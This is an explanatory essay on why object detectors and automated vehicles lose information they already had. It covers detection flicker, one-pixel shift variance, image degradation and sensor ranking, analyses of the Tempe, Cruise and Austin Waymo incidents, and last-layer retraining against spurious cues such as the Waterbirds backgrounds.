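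*Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) lists non-deterministic operators among the causes of unstable detections, but doesn't measure how much they contribute. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the last digits of the sum. Such a small change would normally make a box vanish only if its score were almost exactly at the threshold. An engineer can check for this variation by running the detector repeatedly on one stored frame.

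### A score that crosses the threshold

The pedestrian whose score fell from 0.58 to 0.46 flickered because the threshold of 0.5 lay between the two scores. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector would miss her in both frames, which counts as consistent under the formula. Moving the threshold changes which objects flicker, but some objects will have scores near the new threshold too. Tung and colleagues used only one threshold and did not report how far the scores moved, so it is unclear how many of the switches came from similarly small changes in score.

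Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, looked inside Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to find the step at which each missed object was lost. They used COCO, a standard collection of photographs, where the detectors missed 28.8% and 32.7% of the objects. An object can be lost in several ways:

- No proposed region overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.5.
- A region does, but the detector moves the box off the object when it tries to adjust it.
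- The box is well placed, but the classifier gives the right class a score below 0.3, because it takes the object for background or for something else.
- The box is well placed and scores high enough, but the step that removes duplicates deletes it in favour of a badly placed box with a higher score.

Miller and colleagues attribute the last two to the classifier's scores. Together, these two caused 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's. In the most common failure by far, the classifier mistook a well-placed box for background. Bad adjustments caused at most 2.5% of misses.

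These misses are not necessarily unknown knowns, because a well-placed box is weak evidence that the detector recognised the object. This is especially true of RetinaNet, which evaluates 163,206 boxes in a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, so a box could fit an object by chance. A region from Faster R-CNN is slightly better evidence, because the first stage keeps only the 1,000 regions it ranks as most likely to contain something. Neither result shows whether the missed objects scored higher than empty background. The study also used separate photographs, so it explains where detectors lose objects in general but not why they lose one they found a moment earlier.

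The closest thing to a controlled test of unsteady scores comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes, mostly from lidar data. They score stability from one frame to the next with a Stability Index:

SI = SI_c × (SI_l + SI_e + SI_h) / 3

SI_c measures how steady the confidence score is, and the other three measure how steady the box's location, size (which the paper calls extent) and heading are. Each runs from 0 to 1, but the paper reports the results as percentages. The last three compare the box's errors in two frames after correcting for the object's real movement, so a car does not count as unstable just because it is moving.

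They then trained a detector called CenterPoint further on pairs of altered copies of the same frame, and penalised it when its errors on an object differed between the copies. Ordinary extra training left the index for vehicles at 80.93. Penalising differences in all four properties raised it to 85.42, and penalising differences in confidence alone raised it to 84.04, about 70% of that gain. This share is somewhat inflated because the index multiplies everything by SI_c. After a little retraining, the same detector gave steadier scores on the same test data and its accuracy on vehicles also rose, so much of the unsteadiness did not come from missing information in the lidar data.

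### A shift of one pixel

The pedestrian's image shifts slightly between two frames because she or the car is moving. This should not matter, because most image detectors use convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. Moving an object should therefore just move the features it produces.

The trouble comes from downsampling, in which the network shrinks its feature maps to save computation. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with a single row of values:

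0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

A common form of downsampling, max-pooling, splits the row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1. Now shift the row by one place, moving the value that falls off one end to the other:

0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0

The pairs are now (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The pattern is gone, although the row has the same values in the same cyclic order.

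Zhang's remedy is to take the maximum at every position, blur the result slightly, and then discard every second value. The two versions of the row then give 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which still differ, but by much less. He also examined a classifier called VGG layer by layer and found that, until the first downsampling step, a shifted picture produced the same features, shifted. After that step, this held only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further downsampling step doubled that multiple.

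This experiment isolates downsampling well, because the content of the picture stays the same and the failure begins at a known layer. The remedy also helped modestly in practice. With ResNet50, another classifier, blurring made two shifted copies of a picture 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to receive the same label. Doubling the number of layers added only 0.6 points.

How often a one-pixel shift changes a classifier's answer depends heavily on how the images are prepared. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed classifiers 1,000 images, shifted each by one pixel, and counted how often the top label changed. When they shrank the images and placed them on a black background, the label changed up to about 30% of the time. When they cropped the images as developers do in training, it changed between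 5% and 14% of the time for the networks they list. The 30% figure, which people often quote alone, comes from images unlike those the networks trained on.

These are classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, ran the corresponding test on detectors. They made four copies of each COCO picture, none shifted by more than one pixel in either direction, and searched for the combinations of copies that gave the best and worst accuracy over the whole collection. They measured accuracy with AP50, a standard score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, counting a detection as a match if its IoU is at least 0.5. The gap between best and worst was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. A real camera would not produce the worst shift for every picture, so these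 gaps show how much accuracy can change with a one-pixel shift, not how much it usually does.

Adding Zhang's blur to Faster R-CNN narrowed its gap from 6.4 points to 4.6. Manfredi and Wang report a similar improvement for RetinaNet, from 5.1 to 3.4, but the best and worst scores they print for the blurred version are 7.2 points apart, so the Faster R-CNN result is more reliable. They also tested whether the coarse grid on which CenterNet reports objects caused its gap, but making the grid as fine as the picture reduced the gap only from 8.1 points to 7.6.

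Specialised detectors have the same weakness. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) reports that moving a picture by one or two pixels significantly changes what a text detector finds. The downsampling method in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) makes a classifier perfectly insensitive to shifts in which pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other. Such shifts are artificial, since a moving camera brings new scenery in at the edge.

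In all these tests, the shifted picture contains the same view of the object, so when a shift alone makes the detector lose the pedestrian, the lost detection is a strong candidate for an unknown known.

### Blur, noise and compression

Image quality can also drop from one frame to the next because the camera shakes, its sensor adds noise, or compression discards fine detail. To see which of these matters, Tung and colleagues applied several standard corrections to every frame and measured consistency again. The figures are changes in consistency, in percentage points, averaged over the videos.

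| Correction | Faster-RCNN | Mask-RCNN | RetinaNet | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, to reduce noise | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Compression in the WebP format | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Sharpening (an "unsharp mask") | +3.6 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| WebP compression and sharpening | +5.1 | +3.0 | +3.2 | +1.3 |
| Brightness and contrast | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Mirroring | −5.3 | −5.4 | −7.3 | −10.1 |

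Sharpening helped most, which suggests that blur was a larger problem in these videos than noise. But smoothing removes noise by blurring the picture, so it may have hurt detection as much as it helped. Compression also helped, which seems odd. Tung and colleagues chose it because earlier work found that it breaks up the patterns left by artificial distortions, and it may also have removed fine detail that differed between frames.

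The experiment by Tung and colleagues does not fully isolate blur. They sharpened every frame, including those that were already sharp, and this also raised accuracy for all four detectors, so some of the gain in consistency could come from having fewer misses. A cleaner test would start with a frame in which the detector finds the pedestrian, add the amount of blur present in the next frame, and check whether the detector still finds her. That test would be less realistic. Tung and colleagues used real video on the grounds that artificial changes represent natural ones poorly, for which they cite a 2019 study by Gu and colleagues, *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*.

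It is hard to explain why mirroring reduced accuracy by between 19 and 28 points. Mirroring loses no information, and developers commonly include mirrored pictures in a detector's training. Tung and colleagues suggest that mirroring degraded the structure of the features, but it is unclear why it would. Anyone who plans to use mirrored frames to test for unknown knowns should first check that the detector handles mirrored pictures normally.

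### Partial occlusion

Taherin and colleagues list partial occlusion, such as a van covering half the pedestrian, as one reason a score drops below the threshold, but they don't test it separately.

Wang and colleagues found that CenterPoint's detections became steadier as the number of laser points on an object increased, up to about 125 points, and less steady as distance increased. Occlusion reduces the number of points, but so do distance and small size, and the comparison does not separate these three causes.

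Detectors that receive several frames at once provide other indirect evidence. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), a detector given three adjacent frames scored 4.4 points higher at an IoU of 0.5 than the same kind of detector given one. The paper illustrates the difference with cases of occlusion, motion blur and glare, so the single-frame detector may have missed some objects because its frame lacked the information needed to detect them. But the extra frames could also have helped with clearly visible objects, and a few pictures aren't enough to tell how common each case was.

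A direct test would be to cover the pedestrian a little at a time in one frame and record the detector's score for her at each step. If the detector stops reporting her when only her shoes are hidden, it still had nearly all the information it needed to detect her.

### Training on still photographs

Many detectors learn from separate photographs, which people tend to take with the subject centred and the camera level. Azulay and Weiss argue that showing a network shifted copies of its training pictures teaches it to ignore shifts only in pictures similar to those it trained on. They found a lower failure rate with training-style crops than with pictures on a black background, which fits this explanation, though the pictures on the black background were also smaller.

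Miller and colleagues found that detectors missed objects for similar reasons in two collections of internet photographs, but for different reasons in pictures taken by robots, which are less carefully composed. When a person turned objects around in front of a humanoid robot, the detectors mostly confused one kind of object with another, probably because the training photographs had not included such views. The detectors may never have learned to recognise objects from those angles, so these misses aren't necessarily unknown knowns.

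Training on video might therefore reduce flicker. *Sampling Strategies for Efficient Training of Deep Learning Object Detection Algorithms* (2025) reports that a model for video of keyhole surgery became steadier from frame to frame as the share of labelled frames in its training increased, but the most extreme jumps did not improve with one of the two ways of choosing frames. The study did not compare training on video with training on photographs, and it tested the model on other frames from the same videos.

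Wang and colleagues first retrained a lidar detector on pairs of altered copies of one frame, which raised the index for vehicles from 80.93 to 85.42. When they instead drew the two copies from different moments, up to 16 frames apart, the index rose only to 86.00. Almost all of the gain therefore came without comparing different moments. At least for this detector, ordinary training mainly lacked a penalty for giving different answers to nearly the same input, and training on still pictures can include one. Isolating the effect of photographs on a camera detector would require training two copies of it on equal amounts of material, one on photographs and the other on video frames.

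### Has better accuracy reduced flicker?

Wang and colleagues measured eleven three-dimensional detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of driving recordings, and the more accurate ones were clearly steadier on the whole. In their published figures, the correlation between accuracy and stability is about 0.83 for vehicles and 0.90 for pedestrians, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Several of the detectors share parts of their design, so they are not eleven independent cases, but the figures still don't support the paper's conclusion that accuracy and stability have "no evident correlation".

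The main exception is TransFusion, which combines cameras with lidar. It had the highest accuracy on vehicles but only the seventh-highest stability. Without it, the correlation between accuracy and stability for vehicles is about 0.96. Wang and colleagues suggest that the camera images made its boxes less certain in three-dimensional space. However, its confidence scores fluctuated, while its boxes were about as steady in location as those of the best detectors and steadier than any other detector's in size and heading.

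Developers can also improve stability in ways that reduce accuracy. After the retraining with copies up to 16 frames apart, CenterPoint's stability for pedestrians rose from 68.40 to 73.14, while its accuracy fell from 69.50 to 67.82.

More recent detectors still lose objects they have just recognised. Taherin and colleagues tested three on dashcam video: YOLO11x and YOLO26x, from a widely used family of fast convolutional detectors, and RF-DETR-Large, which uses a transformer. They kept a list of confirmed objects and predicted where each would appear next. In between 56% and 61% of the frames on which they ran the detector, at least one recently detected object had no matching box.

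That figure counts frames, not objects, and a frame of a busy street has many objects to miss. If a frame contained ten confirmed objects, and each had an independent 9% chance of going unmatched, 61% of frames would contain at least one gap. The frames were also a fifth of a second apart, long enough for a pedestrian to step behind a car. Still, many of the gaps must have contained a real object, because filling them with predicted boxes raised accuracy from 0.577 to 0.617 on a scale from 0 to 1. The version that filled the gaps also ran the detector more often, which may explain part of the increase.

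Other recent work covers related tasks. *DetAny4D* (2025) presents a three-dimensional detector that uses video, and reports that its output varies 10% to 30% less over time than that of leading single-frame detectors, with competitive accuracy on individual frames. Occupancy networks estimate from camera images which parts of the space around a car are filled. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found flicker common enough in these networks to build an add-on that reduces it, described in *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation*.

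Camera movement can cause some of the apparent flicker in drone video. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) examined models that label every pixel and found that 15.7% to 29.5% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next. For one model, correcting for the drone's movement lowered the average over five scenes only from 30.25% to 26.24%.

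These figures cannot be compared directly with the 83.2% to 97.1% that Tung and colleagues found, because the measures, the intervals between frames and the videos all differ. More accurate detectors tend to be steadier when the same researchers test them on the same recordings. It is unclear how much flicker has fallen since 2022, and the simplest way to find out would be to run the 2026 detectors on the same eleven videos with the same formula.

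## How does a vehicle fail to act on what its own sensors detected?

A car can detect a pedestrian and still drive on as if she were not there, because a later component discarded or misread the detection. Conversely, a detector that misses a pedestrian for one frame does not necessarily cause an accident, because the driving system also has other sensors, a memory and a map.

A detection passes through several stages between the sensor and the brake. Their order varies across designs, and some designs merge them.

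| Stage | What it does | How it can lose the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes weak detections | Her box scores just below the threshold |
| Fusion | Combines cameras, lidar and radar | A higher-ranked sensor reports nothing, so the software ignores the one that found her |
| Classification | Gives each object a class | It labels her "vehicle" or "unknown" |
| Tracking | Links detections into a history | It starts a new track and abandons the old one |
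| Prediction | Estimates where each object will go | It assumes that she will stand still |
| Planning | Chooses steering and braking | It holds back the brakes or picks the wrong manoeuvre |
| Remote assistance | Puts a question to a human worker | A wrong answer overrides the sensors |

By the data processing inequality, if one stage removes information, later stages can recover it only from another source, such as a second sensor or a stored track.

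### When one sensor outranks another

Madala and Do's camera-first car ignores the lidar's detection of a pedestrian whom its camera model has just lost. A little probability shows what such a ranking costs. If the two sensors make their errors independently, the evidence combines like this:

odds after = odds before × L_camera × L_lidar

Each L is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the sensor's report if a pedestrian is there divided by its probability if nobody is. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm at 1% of empty places. A lidar detection then has a ratio of 0.90/0.01 = 90, and a camera's failure to detect anything has a ratio of 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. If one such place in a hundred contains a pedestrian, the odds are (1/99) × 0.1 × 90, a probability of about 8%. The camera-first car treats that probability as zero, although an 8% chance of a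 pedestrian is a good reason to slow down.

The camera also detected her one frame earlier. If that detection sets the starting probability that she is still there at 90%, the same two reports raise it to about 99%. The car in the example therefore uses neither the lidar's detection nor the camera's earlier one.

Engineers still have a reason to rank sensors. With these numbers, a car that braked whenever either sensor reported a pedestrian would miss only 1% of pedestrians, but it would raise false alarms at about 2% of empty places instead of 1%. The sensors' errors also may not be independent, since heavy rain can degrade both at once.

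The car in the next case, a real one, also ranked its sensors, though the published record does not reveal the order.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence below from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar supplied the first classification, and lidar supplied the rest.

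| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
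| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

For more than five seconds, the car detected something where she was, but it kept changing how it classified the object. This differs from flickering detectors, which lose the object itself.

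Those changes spoiled the predicted path because the software based it on the object's goal and tracking history. The goal depended on the class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of driving along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The tracking history was the list of places where the car had already detected the object. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using that list and started again from a single position, which isn't enough to calculate a speed or direction.

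If she walked at an ordinary pace of 1.3 metres a second, she would have moved about four metres sideways, roughly the width of a traffic lane, between the first detection and 2.5 seconds before impact. A bicycle riding along the road would not move that way. But the software had changed her class to "bicycle" a tenth of a second before that 2.5-second mark, so it was using only about 13 centimetres of her movement.

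The software could still predict her path wrongly while the class stayed the same and it kept her history. It classified her as a "bicycle" from 2.6 until 1.5 seconds before impact, and kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. In a second she would have walked 1.3 metres, and a cyclist might drift that far without leaving the lane. The goal attached to "bicycle" seems to have outweighed this movement. The longer history of her movement would have been much harder to reconcile with that goal.

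The car also had an estimate of her speed from the radar at 5.6 seconds. At 5.2 seconds the lidar detected her, and the software treated her as a new object whose velocity it could not determine. The NTSB says the software favoured some sensors over others and recent detections over older ones, which may be why it stopped using the radar's estimate. The change in her classification could also explain it.

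Ranking the camera above radar and lidar would probably not have helped. The pedestrian becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. By then, radar and lidar had been detecting her for more than three seconds.

#### What the design lacked

The software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. If it had labelled her correctly and kept the label, it might still have predicted from her observed velocity that she would cross, but it could not have assumed from the start that people cross there.

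The car failed in two ways. It had her earlier positions but did not use them, which makes her path an unknown known for the vehicle. It also had no provision for jaywalking, which was an unknown unknown for the vehicle. On Madala and Do's scheme, jaywalking was an unknown known for Uber, because people there knew that pedestrians crossed mid-block and the design did not reflect it. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered it.

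Uber later fixed both faults. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber stated that this version would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her crossing, and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

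Because the test used the same sensor data, it is good evidence that the data contained enough information to avoid the crash, though Uber ran the test itself. It is weaker evidence about the old software, since better software can extract information that the original could not. The new version also included other changes, so the test cannot separate the effect of keeping the history from the effects of the new goal or better classification.

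It is also unclear from the record why the car never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB at one point attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk, but when describing the software, it links crosswalks to a pedestrian's goal and doesn't mention any effect on classification. The bicycle, the darkness or her angle to the lidar might have mattered, but nobody published a test of these factors.

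#### The last 1.2 seconds

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly calculated that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no alert sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

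When the pause ended, the software still did not brake hard. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the design reserved the maximum for collisions that it could prevent entirely. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when it detected the emergency, at 19.3 metres a second (43 mph). The stopping distance at a steady deceleration a is

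d = v² / 2a

At Uber's braking limit, the car needed about 27 metres to stop, so it could not have stopped in time. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road (about 9 metres per second squared), which shortens the stopping distance to 21 metres if the brakes act instantly. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to act, the car braking at that rate would have hit the pedestrian at about 19 mph instead of 39.

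In this last failure, the software had the information and followed a rule that its developers had chosen, as when a chat model is trained to refuse certain requests. The rule may have been a bad one, but by then no information was being lost between the sensor and the planner, so this was not an unknown known in the same sense as the discarded history.

The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which might have stopped it, but Uber's software switched that system off whenever the car drove itself. It did so because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked.

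The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The software's faults fall under risk assessment, because a developer testing an unfinished system on public roads should expect it to misclassify people and should provide another layer of protection.

### San Francisco, October 2023

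In the next crash, the car tracked a pedestrian accurately for more than half a minute and then lost her position, so keeping an object's history would not have been enough.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, struck her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and filed a redacted copy of its findings with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, merged Exponent's timelines with those of a parallel legal investigation.

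The car first detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before it hit her, and classified her correctly. She crossed its lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. By 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own, and at that point neither did.

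The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second, the Cruise car was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact and began to brake at 0.25 seconds, because it had detected occupied space ahead. The braking slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before contact. Koopman objects that the car acted as though it had "forgotten" someone whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away.

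#### Could the car have avoided her?

Exponent calculates that the car would have avoided her if it had requested braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman correctly concludes from this that stopping in time was physically possible, but the software would have had no time to recognise her after she landed.

The car would have had about two more seconds if it had responded to the Nissan's collision. Exponent nevertheless suggests that it might have hit her even then, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds. A quick stop at 2.9 seconds should have been enough, but the software would have had to treat an accident in the next lane as a danger to the car's own lane. The published evidence does not show that Cruise's software had such a rule, so the missed chance looks more like a design gap than an unknown known.

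#### How the car took her for a side collision

After an impact, a separate part of the software, the collision detection system, selected the car's response. A frontal collision with a person should have triggered an emergency stop. The system located the impact using the pedestrian's track from just before it. By then the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the system classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

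The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end, but the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for a place to stop further on. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The error behind the vehicle's movement after the collision was in the pedestrian's tracked position. Exponent rules out unstable classification, a factor at Tempe, as the cause of this movement. The collision detection system treated every object that was not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so a correct label on the same wrong track would have led to the same pullover.

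While she was under the car, three sources of information might have corrected the mistake:

- A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. Their presence in the image proves little on its own, since pixels contain a great deal that a model cannot extract.
- The software briefly detected her legs, but it neither classified nor tracked them. This is better evidence, because some part of the system had responded to her.
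- The wheels turned at different speeds because her body was resisting them. The software did use this information, but as a sign of a mechanical fault. It put the car into a degraded state at 5.8 seconds, and the car finally stopped at 8.8 seconds.

The wheel data probably kept the car from dragging her farther, since Koopman notes that the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet. The system responded to the effect of a person under the car, but it never represented that a person was there.

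Remote assistance contractors in Arizona also had the information. They connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, saw the pedestrian on the bonnet, heard the bumps and found the car already pulling over without waiting for them. The published record doesn't show whether they could have stopped it in the few seconds that remained. Cruise's crisis team did not establish that the car had dragged her until 3:45 the next morning, when it used data the contractors already had.

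The strongest evidence that the vehicle had an unknown known is its brief detection of her legs, together with the track that ended just before she fell. The tracker lost her position, and the collision detection system relied on the tracker's remaining data. Cruise redacted details needed to judge how strong this evidence is. The public text omits the confidence of the leg detection, which sensor it came from, and why no component passed it on. Exponent also worked from data that Cruise supplied, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigations present the company as favourably as possible.

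#### The recall

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 driving systems (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company stated that a car with the updated software would have stayed stationary after the October impact.

The company describes the remedy as an update to the collision detection system and mentions no change to the tracker that lost the pedestrian or to the camera software that failed to follow her legs. A car can stay still after a collision without locating the person, so the update could prevent another dragging without fixing the loss of information. The company also says in the recall that the car "braked aggressively" before contact, although Exponent's figures show that it had barely slowed.

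### Austin, January 2026

A remote worker can help a car interpret what it detects, but the car can also act on the worker's answer instead of evidence it already has. This may have happened in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026.

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo robotaxi approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The robotaxi's software sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the worker answered no. The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and one more vehicle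 followed it, but there was no crash.

The car waited, as Texas law required, until it received a person's answer. This suggests that the car had the right information and stopped using it because of that answer, but there are at least two other explanations.

The software's scores for the lights and stop arms may have been too low for it to decide. If so, its question flagged a known unknown, and the system handled the uncertainty properly until the worker made a mistake. Stopping would then have been a precaution, not evidence that the software had recognised the signals.

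The vehicle may also have recognised the signals and then doubted them because other drivers were ignoring them. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) appears to describe the same exchange and reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, which does not establish that one caused the other.

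If the car did have good evidence of its own, letting the remote worker's answer override it was the same kind of mistake as ranking cameras above lidar. As an invented example, suppose the sensors had made it 95% likely that the signals were active, and that remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "no", the odds that the signals were active are 19 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.39, which is a probability of 28%. A car that combined the two sources would have stayed where it was or asked again. With a weaker initial detection, the car should have followed the worker's answer.

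It is just as unclear what the worker could see, because the NTSB does not describe the images on the worker's screen. The flashing lights may have been in plain view, too small to make out, or outside the picture. If they were in plain view, the information reached the worker, who misread it. Otherwise, it was lost between the car and the worker.

The NTSB has not determined that human error caused the illegal pass, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The agency's preliminary report gives no probable cause and does not describe what the car had perceived. It does mention several similar incidents in Austin, and Waymo had already recalled its software the month before. This exchange may not explain the other incidents.

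To decide whether the bus was an unknown known for the car, investigators would need the car's scores for the lights and stop arms when it stopped and when it moved off, the images it sent to Michigan, and the rule its software used to weigh the reply. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

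## Why do image models compute features that their answers ignore?

A single network can lose information between its features and its answer, much as a car can lose a pedestrian between its sensors and its brakes. Most layers of an image classifier turn pixels into features, numbers that rise and fall with things such as feathers, fur or water. The last layer, which is the readout, multiplies each feature φ by a weight w and adds up the results to give every class a score:

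score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + b

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. An accurate feature can have no effect on that answer if its weight is close to zero or if another feature outweighs it.

### Birds on the wrong background

A cue is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset to study such cues by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of scenery. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, and the other 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

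In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet50 classifier on these pictures. They sorted the test pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and the lowest accuracy in any group was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%. A network trained without any mismatched pictures scored 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without them. Both networks had good features for birds, but the background overrode them.

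To repair this, they kept every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on a small set of held-out pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. They did the same for hair colour in photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and for two text tasks, sorting pairs of sentences by how they relate (MultiNLI) and spotting toxic comments (CivilComments). The figures are percentages.

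| Dataset | Spurious cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | Sex | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Mention of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages fell because they weight the groups by their share of the training data, where the cue is usually right.

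This is strong evidence that the networks had the information. The new last layer differs from the old one only in its weights, so it is just as simple. Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group, did about as well as the new layer on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it was three points better.

ResNet50 had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so its bird features may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small network from scratch on pictures with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, the network relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still identify the bottom half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing.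 If it showed a car or a truck, the new layer did well only when the top digit disagreed with the label in at least 1% of the training pictures. Without those exceptions, the network apparently never learned to recognise cars and trucks well, and changing the last layer cannot add the missing features.

The repair also requires someone to have noticed the cue and labelled pictures for it. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a 2023 follow-up by Qiu and colleagues that avoids these group labels by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the network does worse.

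### Why training favours the easier cue

Suppose the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. The bird feature is fainter, at +0.2 for a waterbird and −0.2 for a landbird, but it is always right. For each picture, training changes a weight in proportion to the feature's value multiplied by the error, which is the probability that the network has yet to assign to the correct label. Both weights start at zero, so the error is 0.5 on every picture. The average changes towards the correct label are

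background: 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) × 1 = 0.45

bird: 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.10

With these weights, the background contributes 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 to the score and the bird only 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. Once the background alone makes the correct label 95% likely, the error on the matching pictures falls to 0.05 and they barely change the weights, so only the mismatched 5% still shift the weights much towards the bird.

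In this toy example, the exceptions would eventually make the model rely on the bird, because the bird always predicts the correct label. A large network can instead memorise its 240 exceptions, which removes the training error that would otherwise correct the weights. This may be why Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results when they refitted the last layer on held-out pictures than on pictures the network had trained on.

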